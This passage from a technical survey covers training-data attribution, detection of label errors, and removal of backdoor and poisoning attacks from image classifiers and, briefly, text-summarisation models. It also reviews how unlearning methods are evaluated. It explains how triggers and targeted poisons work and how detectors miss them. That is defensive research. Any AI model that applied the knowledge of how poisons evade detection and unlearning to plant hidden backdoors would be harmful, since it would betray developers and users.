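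Myrtakis and colleagues used TracIn to compare self-influence with three ways of combining a point's effects over a trusted set. They tested three image datasets and three tables of numerical data. Self-influence was best at finding random wrong labels, but it did much worse when the errors affected only one class. It also did worse when there were few errors, partly because of the measure they used, the F1 score. Here, F1 equals the share of errors found when the developer flags exactly as many points as there are errors, so a random ranking would get about 0.05 with 5% wrong labels and 0.30 with 30%.

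Summing the effects on the trusted loss did worst. Myrtakis and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, since a point can help some trusted examples and harm others. This fits the weak results Li and colleagues got for TracIn with the loss. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the sum, because Myrtakis and colleagues say they ranked every score from highest to lowest, and under their definition a high sum marks a *helpful* point.

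Label errors are harder to distinguish in more difficult images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST with fewer than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. The paper suggests that this was probably due to limited training data, a more complex model and using only the last layer's Hessian.

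### Comparison with simple filters

A developer can also look for wrong labels using only the classifier's predictions. The self-confidence filter flags the points whose given label has the lowest predicted probability. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes Confident Learning, which trains several models, each on all but one portion of the data, and uses their predictions to estimate how often each class is mistaken for another. Area Under Margin tracks predictions during training.

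Training on only part of the data matters because a network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it confidently. Choosing by loss missed D in the three-point classifier for a similar reason. If the developer instead predicts each point from the other two, the error is 1.1 for A, 1.4 for B and 3.4 for D. This version of the filter correctly picks D without gradients or trusted labels, but it needs a few more training runs.

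Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, found that ranking examples by training loss detected planted label errors better than the influence methods they tried. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, tested methods on human annotators' real mistakes. They trained a ResNet-34 on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by paid online workers, then deleted suspected errors and retrained. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

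| Rule for deletion | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Self-confidence | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| LiSSA | 91.49 | 90.05 | 83.38 | 60.48 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| Self-influence with LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
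| Gradient outliers, best of three versions | 92.21 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 61.40 |

Self-confidence was within 0.3 points of both TracIn and LiSSA on every dataset. It did better than TracIn on two of the four datasets and better than LiSSA on three. On this evidence, the extra work of computing influence scores had almost no benefit.

The comparison doesn't show how well influence scores work with a trusted set, because Chhabra and colleagues used the training data itself as the reference. The training data is a weak reference because the gradient of the total training loss is close to zero after training. Li and colleagues did use a trusted set, but they compared their scores only with similarity and random selection. Neither experiment therefore tests influence scores computed with a trusted set against a good confidence filter.

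The best results came from a method that looks for unusual gradients, usually in the network's last layer. Two of its three versions flag the examples with the largest gradients. In the last layer, the size of a gradient is the size of the prediction error times the size of the features, so these versions work much like a confidence filter. The best version also differed between datasets, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

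Finding more errors doesn't guarantee a better classifier. On an artificial dataset of 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, all three versions identified the 20 wrong labels with 96% to 98% accuracy. Deleting points and retraining raised test accuracy from 90% to 96% with one version but lowered it to 87% with the other two.

A confidence filter is the sensible first choice for ordinary label cleaning. Attribution scores computed with a trusted set are more promising when the developer wants to correct a particular behaviour, such as confusion between two classes, because a confidence filter ranks the examples in the same order whichever behaviour needs correcting.

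### Gains and losses from deletion

Deleting harmful points helps most when there are many errors to remove. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, scored the training points of four ordinary datasets by their effect on validation performance, deleted up to 5% of them, and retrained a logistic regression. Accuracy rose by about 10% on a dataset of bank customers but hardly changed on the other three, where they suspect the model was already close to its best. In another experiment, the data arrived in batches, and a third of the labels in each batch were wrong. Deleting 10% of each batch improved accuracy on every dataset except the bank one.

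An increase in overall accuracy can hide damage to a small class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from the filtered dataset. A classifier tends to be unsure about rare examples, so a filter can mistake them for errors. A developer can guard against this by counting the proposed deletions in each class and manually reviewing any class that would lose an unusually large share of its examples.

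In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025), Nahin, Xiao and colleagues instead give each training point a separate score for every class. A point that harms all classes is a good candidate for deletion, but deleting one that helps cats and harms dogs involves a trade-off. Such points can still help both classes in combination. If one point scores +3 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another scores −1 and +3, giving both more weight improves each class by an estimated 2. Nahin and colleagues therefore adjust the weights of the training points to improve chosen classes, while keeping the estimated effect on every class above a set threshold.

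## Removing poisoned examples

Poisoned training data has been altered by someone to make a classifier trained on it misclassify inputs. In a backdoor attack, the classifier works normally unless an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, which makes it output the class the attacker chose. A targeted attack makes the classifier misclassify one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack lowers its overall accuracy.

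An indiscriminate attack noticeably lowers test accuracy. Backdoor and targeted attacks hardly change it, because ordinary test images neither carry the trigger nor include the attacker's target. Filters for wrong labels are unlikely to detect these attacks either. When several images share a trigger and a false label, a classifier trained without one of them can learn the false label from the others, so it will probably still predict that label with confidence for the missing image. Some targeted attacks also leave every label correct.

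The developer therefore usually starts from a wrong output. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, give the example of a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and expect developers to discover such errors after deployment or through deliberate testing. The developer then has to trace the error to the training points that caused it, remove their effect, and check that the error is gone. The search usually misses some of the bad points.

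### When some of the poison stays in the data

Corrective unlearning, as Goel and colleagues define it, covers this case. The developer has the trained model, the training data and a list of some of the bad points. The identified fraction α is the number of bad points on the list divided by the number in the whole dataset. Goel and colleagues assume that the list is a random sample of the bad points, as it would be if staff had carefully inspected a random part of the data. They judge a method by two measures:

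- Corrected accuracy is the share of affected test inputs that the classifier assigns to their true class. For a backdoor, the affected inputs are those that carry the trigger.
- Retain accuracy is the accuracy on all other test inputs.

The experiments used two kinds of fault in the CIFAR-10 training data. The first was a backdoor, made by adding a small white mark to 500 photographs (1% of the data) and giving them all the same label. For the second, the labels of half the cats and half the dogs were swapped, 5,000 photographs in all. Each unlearning method was then given between 10% and 100% of the faulty examples.

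Retraining from scratch improved steadily as α rose with the swapped labels, but with the backdoor it brought no improvement until the developer had identified more than 80% of the poisons. At 80%, 100 poisoned photographs remain among 49,600, which is enough for the network to learn the trigger again. This fits another experiment, which started with only 100 poisoned photographs and showed the same pattern.

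The three-point classifier with two copies of D behaves similarly, since its answer stays wrong until both copies are gone.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), handled the backdoor much better than retraining did. SSD shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. It restored corrected accuracy with only 10% of the poisons identified, and took about two minutes on average, compared with 50 for retraining. But it lowered retain accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it didn't correct the swapped labels at all.

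Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because a backdoor depends on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. They divided each weight's importance to the forget set by its importance to the other data. The backdoor produced a few ratios of around 800, but no ratio for the swapped labels reached 200, so SSD had no small group of weights to shrink.

These results also mean that a good KLoM doesn't show that the backdoor is gone when the forget set misses some of the poisoned examples. The retrained model still has the backdoor in that case, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would reproduce the backdoor, and a method that removed the backdoor would get a worse KLoM.

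Researchers who planted the poisons can compare the corrected classifier with a model trained without any of them. Goel and colleagues suggest asking how large α must be before a method's corrected accuracy reaches, say, 90% of that model's. A developer facing a real attack can't train such a model and has to measure the classifier's behaviour on affected inputs instead.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the difference between the two faults by their regularity, meaning how much the bad points have in common. They propose measuring it by how often a model trained without a bad point still predicts that point's false label. Random label errors have low regularity. Any that the developer misses mainly affect the network's predictions for those same examples, so removing most of the errors removes most of the harm. A trigger has high regularity,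 because the network can learn the rule from a few images and apply it to every other image with the mark. Removing most of the images with a trigger may therefore remove almost none of the harm. Labels swapped between two classes lie in between.

### Tracing one misclassified image

A simple approach is to compute EK-FAC or TRAK scores for the misclassified image and delete the training points that most support the wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with three attacks: a visible patch trigger, a faint trigger spread over the whole image, and Witches' Brew (a targeted attack that leaves the labels correct). They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 125, or 350 for the patch attack, which needed more images to take effect.

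The plain scores often failed. For the faint trigger in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged every poisoned image, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the dataset. For Witches' Brew, EK-FAC found 17% of the poisons with a precision of 0.8%, slightly worse than the 1% that random selection would give. TRAK's precision was exactly 1%.

A likely reason is that many clean images also support the wrong answer. If a trigger makes the network classify a truck as a cat, thousands of ordinary cat photographs also push it towards "cat". Each may have only a small positive score, but there are far more of them than poisoned images.

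Δ-Influence looks at how the scores change when the developer alters the test image:

1. Compute the EK-FAC score of every training point, with the loss on the misclassified image under its wrong label as the target. A positive score means that removing the point would weaken the wrong answer.
2. Alter the test image with a standard transformation, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colours, and give it a random new label.
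3. Compute the scores again and subtract the old ones. For training point *i* and transformation *j*, the change is Δ(*i*, *j*) = score of *i* for the altered image − score of *i* for the original image.
4. Repeat with other transformations. Flag a training point if its score falls by more than a set threshold in all of them, or in all but a small number, usually one.

The idea is that a poison's high score depends on the link between the trigger and the false label, and altering the image and label breaks that link. In the original three-point classifier, D's score for the wrong answer at *x* = 1 is +0.147. Changing the label there to +1 lowers it to −0.162 and raises the scores of A and B. In the tests on images, the poisons' scores fell consistently, while those of clean images mostly changed little or in no clear direction.

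The vote is necessary because some clean images' scores also fall far under a single transformation. If a clean image's score fell past the threshold at random half the time, the rule, which allows one exception among eight transformations, would flag that image only 3.5% of the time. But high precision is hard to achieve when only 1% of the data is poisoned. If all 49,500 clean images in CIFAR-10 behaved like this, the rule would still flag about 1,700 of them, more than three times the number of poisons.

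The table compares Δ-Influence with EK-FAC, TRAK and three detectors that don't use attribution scores. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for unusual groups in the network's internal values, and frequency analysis looks for artificial patterns in the images. Each cell gives recall (the share of poisons found) and then precision, both in per cent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, faint trigger | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, patch | CIFAR-100, faint trigger | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew |
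|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 3.6 | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 82.6 / 1.3 | 78.4 / 0.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 |
| Activation clustering | 94.9 / 2.2 | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 96.3 / 1.6 | 100 / 0.6 | 55.2 / 0.3 |
| Frequency analysis | 72.3 / 8.0 | 3.2 / 0.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 | 85.7 / 5.3 | 2.4 / 0.1 | 78.4 / 1.8 |
| TRAK | 93.6 / 1.9 | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.4 | 96.8 / 0.5 | 48.0 / 0.2 |
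| EK-FAC | 67.1 / 2.8 | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 70.0 / 3.2 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 47.2 / 0.4 |
| Δ-Influence | 99.1 / 17.6 | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 96.9 / 37.3 | 100 / 2.9 | 62.4 / 2.1 |

Li, Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged images and counted a removal as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases and hardly lowered test accuracy. The next best detectors, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three. Δ-Influence also had the highest precision in every case except Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where frequency analysis did better.

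Both changes to the test image matter. Changing only the label found at least 97% of the poisons with either trigger, but only 1% to 6% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Changing only the image generally flagged fewer clean examples but missed many poisons, including about three-quarters of those with the faint trigger in CIFAR-10.

### The puzzle of Witches' Brew

Δ-Influence flagged only 19% of the Witches' Brew poisons in CIFAR-10, but retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack's success rate at 100%. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisons are effective and that their method finds those.

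Another possible explanation is the removal of clean images. At a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set held about 97 poisons and 2,800 clean images, while the comparison set held no clean images. Witches' Brew targets a single test image, and Ilyas and colleagues found that deleting 250 or fewer well-chosen training photographs changes the prediction for about half of all test images. Deleting 2,800 clean images that support the wrong answer might therefore have corrected it even if the poisons had stayed. Deleting only the 97 poisons, or only the 2,800 clean images, could distinguish between the two explanations.

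The detector's ranking gives another reason for doubt. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random poison ranks above a random clean image, was 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Most of the poisons therefore looked less suspicious than a typical clean image.

Starting from a known poison in the training set, rather than from a misclassified test image, was an unreliable way to remove Witches' Brew poisons. It worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. The attack's changes to the training images differ from the network's inputs at test time, so one poison may have little connection with the others.

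### The cost of deleting clean images

Plain EK-FAC did better on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, where Li, Li and colleagues poisoned a bigger share of the data. The next table shows how many clean images each method removed there, and how much that reduced accuracy. "Voting" means the developer combined the scores for ten misclassified images the same way Δ-Influence combines transformations.

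| Trigger | Method | Misclassified images used | Recall | Precision | Attack success after retraining | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | EK-FAC | 1 | 99.1% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 68.7% |
| Patch | EK-FAC with voting | 10 | 97.2% | 48.9% | 1.6% | 77.8% |
| Patch | Δ-Influence | 1 | 100% | 49.0% | 0.8% | 79.7% |
| Patch | Δ-Influence | 10 | 100% | 67.2% | 0.8% | 79.9% |
| Faint | EK-FAC | 1 | 99.3% | 10.5% | 0% | 72.4% |
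| Faint | EK-FAC with voting | 10 | 99.3% | 24.2% | 0.3% | 73.6% |
| Faint | Δ-Influence | 1 | 99.3% | 25.8% | 0% | 75.4% |
| Faint | Δ-Influence | 10 | 99.3% | 28.7% | 0.3% | 75.0% |

Every method removed the backdoor, but for the patch, accuracy was 11 points lower with plain EK-FAC than with Δ-Influence. With voting over ten misclassified images, EK-FAC was about as precise as Δ-Influence was with one. A developer who has collected several errors with the same cause may therefore not need Δ-Influence's transformations.

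Checking the content of flagged examples can also raise precision. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) screened high-influence examples for signs such as toxic wording and reached 85% to 92% precision, but they tested text-summarisation models with at least 2.5% of the data poisoned.

The effect of wrongly flagged images depends on the unlearning method. Li, Li and colleagues tested five methods on the sets of images flagged by Δ-Influence, and retraining from scratch and catastrophic forgetting did best. Catastrophic forgetting continues training the existing network on the retain set. Both methods only leave the wrongly flagged clean images out of training, and losing a few thousand of those usually does a network little harm.

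SSD and SCRUB also removed the poison but lost more accuracy. SCRUB pushes the network away from its old answers on the forget set, so if most of that set is clean, it pushes the network away from thousands of correct answers. With the larger sets that EK-FAC, spectral signatures and activation clustering flagged, SCRUB reduced the classifier to guessing, and the backdoor disappeared only because the network had stopped working. The fifth method, Bad Teacher, which trains the network to give random outputs on the forget set, failed to remove the poison.

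### When the developer knows every poison

Unlearning without full retraining can fail even when the forget set contains every poisoned example and nothing else. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with all the poisoned examples identified and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every type of poison.

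For an indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisons in CIFAR-10, they obtained these test accuracies from a ResNet-18:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poisons | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 43.3% |
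| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

Continued training performed almost as well as retraining. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, reduced the network's accuracy to chance among ten classes, and both methods that changed only the last layers made the poisoned model worse. Against targeted attacks, continued training typically failed even though test accuracy stayed high, but gradient ascent reduced the harm. A developer could therefore easily choose the wrong method by relying on results from a different attack.

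Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a harmless poison to measure what remains after unlearning. They added random noise to some training images, kept a record of it, and later tested whether the network's gradients were correlated with the recorded noise. If unlearning is perfect, the average correlation score is zero. In one test it was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the correlation remained. Most of the eight methods had appeared to work well when tested with a standard membership inference attack.

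They propose two reasons for the failures. The first is that poisons shift the weights further than the same number of ordinary training points do, so a short unlearning run can't reverse the shift. The second is that poisons shift the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to the gradients of clean data, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse it either. The second reason makes sense for a backdoor, because clean images don't contain the trigger and training on them does little to change the network's response to it. The evidence comes from linear and logistic regressions, where retraining has a unique solution and the shift is easy to measure, and it may not fully apply to deep networks.

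Continued training failed, which seems to conflict with the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, where catastrophic forgetting succeeded. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Li, Li and colleagues followed the protocol of Goel and colleagues, which runs catastrophic forgetting on CIFAR-10 for a quarter as many steps as full training, well above the 10% limit. They also deleted thousands of clean images along with the poisons, which may have helped correct the targeted prediction.

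An independent benchmark, *MUBox* (2025), supports the more pessimistic result. It also assumed that the developer had identified the poisoned data. Several methods improved the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while the attack success rate remained high, so a rise in test accuracy isn't evidence that a method has removed the poison's effect.

### Methods that tolerate missing poisons

Newer methods try to remove the effect of poisoning without finding every poisoned example. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves SSD by making its estimates of each weight's importance less sensitive to outliers. The developer doesn't know how many poisoned examples there are, so it is difficult to know when to stop changing weights. Potion changes more and more weights until accuracy on the known poisoned examples, measured against their false labels, drops below a threshold. This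 accuracy tends to drop suddenly when the trigger stops working.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the number of known poisoned images ranged from one to all of them, Potion corrected 94% of the poison on average, SSD corrected 83%, and retraining corrected 41%. Potion lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and SSD lowered it by 5.7.

Potion relies on the fault being concentrated in a few weights. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues compared it with other methods on three types of fault, which were random label errors, swapped classes and a trigger. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over the three faults and over ten settings, in which between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images had been identified.

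| Method | Corrupted images assigned to their true class | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM first adds new neurons to the network. It then pushes the original part of the network away from the false labels on the known bad images. Next, it trains on all the data, including the bad images, while steering what the network learns from them into the new neurons. Finally, it discards those neurons. In a test with a trigger, where half of the poisoned images were known, this cut the network's agreement with the false labels from 99% to about 10%, which is chance level. The same settings worked for all three faults, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know which kind is present.

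How well these methods work also depends on the share of data that is poisoned. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested Potion and a new method, CUTS, on a backdoor in CIFAR-10. With 2% of the data poisoned, Potion cut the attack's success from 100% to 2.3% and kept the classifier's accuracy at 95.3%. With 10% poisoned, accuracy after Potion fell to 18.2%. CUTS, which doesn't need the original training data, held attack success to about 2% even with 20% poisoned, though the classifier's accuracy varied between 78% and 91%.

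*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RELOAD, which takes one gradient step away from the forget set, resets the weights estimated to hold the most information about it, and trains on the retain set until the network converges. With 100 poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy even when the developer had identified only ten of them. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but took much more computation.

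This result is surprising because the last step trains on the 90 poisons that the developer missed, which, according to Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, should teach the network the trigger again. They did not include RELOAD in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it would work as well with their 1,000 corrupted images.

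## Testing a removal against retraining from scratch

A removal can fail because the developer chose the wrong points or because the unlearning method left their effect in the classifier. To check the choice, the developer deletes the points, retrains from scratch, and compares the result with a classifier retrained after deleting the same number of random points. To check the unlearning method, the developer compares the altered classifier with classifiers retrained from scratch on the remaining data.

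### Was the right set chosen?

*dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution scores, treats deleting data and retraining as the gold standard for testing those scores. In a common version of this test, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether predictions flipped after retraining.

The random baseline allows for the small changes that any retraining causes. It also guards against crediting a deletion with fixing an error that retraining alone would fix. If one network happened to make the error, most other networks trained on the same data may not make it. Retraining would then correct it whichever points the developer deleted, or even if they deleted none. It is therefore worth retraining on the full dataset too.

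Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat, though. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed scores from untrained networks with random weights, and even these scores did better than random deletion. Perhaps such scores mostly pick out similar-looking photographs, which often belong to the same class as the test input. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used a stricter baseline, deleting random points from the test input's own class. The experiment covered 100 test inputs, with three retraining runs for each deletion.

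A developer who compares a chosen set with only one random set could get a flattering result by luck. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) tested deleting the 2% to 10% of CIFAR-10 scored as most valuable, and accuracy after retraining fell steadily as the share grew. Random deletion gave much less stable results, and accuracy sometimes rose when more data was deleted.

### How many networks to train

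Suppose the margin on a photograph varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting some training points lowers its average by 0.5. If the developer trains one network with those points and one without them, the difference between the two margins has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it has the wrong sign 36% of the time. With 32 networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference in average margin falls to 0.25, and the effect is two standard errors from zero. If the deletion lowers the average by 2, two networks of each kind are enough for the same confidence.

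Testing the removal of a single example requires the most training runs. To measure the separate effects of 50 training examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the examples.

Unlearning adds its own randomness. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) ran several unlearning methods with ten seeds each on photographs of 105 celebrities. One test used a random 0.1% of the photographs as the forget set. A method that trains the network on random labels for the forget set left accuracy on those photographs an average of 49 percentage points below retraining, with a standard deviation of 34. A single seed could therefore have given a result close to retraining or far below it.

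The forget set contained only about 18 photographs, so each one counted for more than five percentage points, which explains part of the spread. *RULER* (2026) repeated its tests with five more forget sets of each size on ten datasets. For one of its measures, the standard deviation between forget sets was up to 0.112 for sets of at most 12 points, and at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. Small deletion requests are therefore the hardest to evaluate and need the most repeats.

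### Forget, retain and test accuracy

The easiest way to check an unlearning method is to compare the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and ordinary test data with that of a model retrained from scratch. After a random deletion, accuracy on the forget set shouldn't drop sharply, though many people expect it to.

If the training photographs are independent draws from one population and the developer chooses the forget set at random, the retrained network will, on average, classify the forgotten photographs as well as the test photographs. The network depends only on the retain set, so the forgotten photographs are independent of it, and they come from the same population as the test photographs. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof, which holds for any training procedure.

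Their experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the proof. They deleted a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs and compared retraining with four unlearning methods. SalUn trains on the deleted photographs with random labels, but changes only the weights that matter most to them. AMUN trains on slightly altered versions of the deleted photographs with deliberately wrong labels. The last column gives the average gap from retraining across the accuracies and a membership inference statistic.

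| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.75% | 100.00% | 94.35% | 0.13 |
| SalUn | 99.10% | 99.93% | 94.16% | 2.30 |
| AMUN | 99.70% | 99.80% | 93.77% | 3.92 |
| Continued training on the retain set | 99.74% | 99.84% | 93.82% | 3.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.02% | 20.35% | 20.39% | 64.79 |

The retrained networks were 0.4 points more accurate on the forgotten photographs than on the test photographs, about the difference one would expect by chance with sets of this size. Gradient ascent had the lowest forget accuracy, 20%, below even the retrained networks, but it reached that figure by ruining the whole classifier, so a lower forget accuracy is not necessarily better. SalUn's forget accuracy was still more than four points above that of the retrained networks, because it continued to classify correctly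 some photographs that a retrained network would have got wrong.

The proof doesn't apply if the forget set isn't random. A network retrained without any photographs of one class can't learn to predict it, so its accuracy on that class should be zero. If the photographs in the forget set have false labels, accuracy measured against those labels should also fall.

Matching all three accuracies still isn't enough, because an unlearned network could have the same forget accuracy as a retrained one but misclassify different photographs. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a photograph with a margin of 6 counts the same as one with a margin of 2.

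### Membership inference attacks

A membership inference attack uses the network's confidence in its predictions, which accuracy doesn't measure. In a common version, the evaluator trains a small classifier to tell the unlearned network's outputs on half of the forgotten photographs from its outputs on an equal number of test photographs. The evaluator then tries the classifier on the other half of the forgotten photographs and an equal number of new test photographs. If the classifier is right only 50% of the time, it can't distinguish forgotten photographs from ones the network never saw.

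The attack's accuracy on the unlearned network should be compared with its accuracy on a retrained network, not just with the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if the forgotten photographs are unusually hard to classify, the attack may distinguish them from test photographs even after perfect unlearning.

An attack that applies one rule to all photographs is weak because some photographs are much easier to classify than others. Suppose that an easy photograph has a margin of 6 in networks that never saw it and 7 in networks that unlearned it, while a hard photograph has margins of 0 and 2. No single threshold can separate the two kinds of network for both photographs, because the easy photograph's margin is higher than the hard one's in every case. An attack can tell the networks apart if it uses a separate threshold for each photograph, such as 6.5 for the easy one and 1 for the hard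 one.

Andreou and colleagues found that such an attack can reveal little. They removed every photograph of one person and tested the networks on new photographs of that person. The attack's results for every unlearning method were within 0.05 of its result for retraining, yet one method left the network recognising the person 89 points more often than a retrained network did. The researchers suggest that either the methods protect privacy about equally well or the attack was too weak for this dataset.

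### U-LiRA: a separate attack for each photograph

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a much stronger attack called U-LiRA, which learns a separate rule for each photograph:

1. Train many networks on random halves of the data, and have each one unlearn many different random forget sets.
2. Set aside half of the resulting networks as targets.
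3. For one photograph, collect the margins of the other networks, separating those that unlearned it from those that never trained on it. Fit a bell curve to each group.
4. Compute a target network's margin on the photograph, and guess "forgotten" or "never seen" according to which curve makes that margin more likely.
5. Repeat for equal numbers of forgotten and never-seen photographs, and report the share of correct guesses.

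The test used 256 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method was applied to every network 40 separate times, each time to remove a different set of 200 photographs from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks per method. For each photograph, the curves were fitted using 128 networks in each group.

Without any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the simpler attacks were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, one of which was SCRUB, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the simpler attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so a simpler attack may be good enough for choosing between methods, though not for claiming that one is private.

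The separate results for each photograph also showed harm that an average would hide. Every method made some forgotten photographs easier to identify than before. One method raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. It made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained photographs, even though the people in them hadn't asked for any change.

Chance also affects how well unlearning protects a given person. Hayes and colleagues chose one photograph that the U-LiRA attack usually identified easily, and ran the attack on 100 networks that had unlearned it and differed only in the order of their training batches. The attack failed on ten of them.

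These networks may have been easier to attack than most. They reached only 73% test accuracy, because each trained on half of the data and without the usual random crops and flips. Such networks probably memorise more of their training photographs than a carefully trained classifier would.

### Why a useless classifier can pass U-LiRA

U-LiRA compares forgotten photographs with never-seen photographs in the same unlearned network, so it doesn't check whether that network behaves like a retrained one. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a method that makes every network output a margin of 7 for every photograph. U-LiRA's attack then labels every photograph "forgotten", which is correct only for the forgotten ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as for perfect unlearning. A network that guesses at random also passes the test, for a similar reason.

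An unlearning method can do well on U-LiRA while damaging the model. In one experiment, setting the learning rate of gradient ascent too high brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50%, which is chance level, while the model's validation accuracy dropped by 20%. Reports of U-LiRA results should therefore include the model's accuracy.

*Data-Unlearn-Bench* (Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem with random forget sets. The effect of removing one point may depend on which others are removed with it. If two training photographs are near-duplicates, a random forget set will rarely contain both, so U-LiRA will rarely test removing them together. The attack also assumes that margins follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that an unlearning method can produce margins with two separate peaks, and that the attack then does worse than it should.

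### KLoM: comparing margins with retraining

KLoM, which Georgiev and colleagues introduced, compares unlearned networks with retrained ones directly. The evaluator trains 100 networks on the retain set, trains another 100 on all the data, and applies the unlearning method to each of the second 100. For one input *x*, each network gives a margin. The evaluator sorts the margins into 20 bins and computes

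KLoM(*x*) = Σ *P*(*b*) ln(*P*(*b*) / *Q*(*b*)),

adding over the bins. *P*(*b*) is the share of retrained networks whose margin falls in bin *b*, and *Q*(*b*) is the share of unlearned networks. If the shares match in every bin, each logarithm is zero and so is the score.

When both sets of margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the exact value is half the squared difference between their averages. Suppose that the retrained networks average 2 on a forgotten photograph:

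| Networks | Average margin | KLoM |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2 | 0 |
| Untouched | 6 | (6 − 2)²/2 = 8 |
| Unlearning stopped too early | 4 | (4 − 2)²/2 = 2 |
| Unlearning pushed too far | −1 | (−1 − 2)²/2 = 4.5 |

Pushing the margin from 6 to −1 gives a worse KLoM score than stopping early, because −1 is further from the margin retraining would give. Many people would still take it for thorough forgetting, because the network then misclassifies the photograph.

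KLoM has to be computed separately for each photograph. If a method leaves half of the forgotten photographs with a margin of 4 and pushes the other half to 0, their average margin is 2, which is correct, but each photograph has a KLoM of 2. This can realistically happen because different photographs need different amounts of unlearning to reach the right margin, and most methods stop unlearning all of them at the same time.

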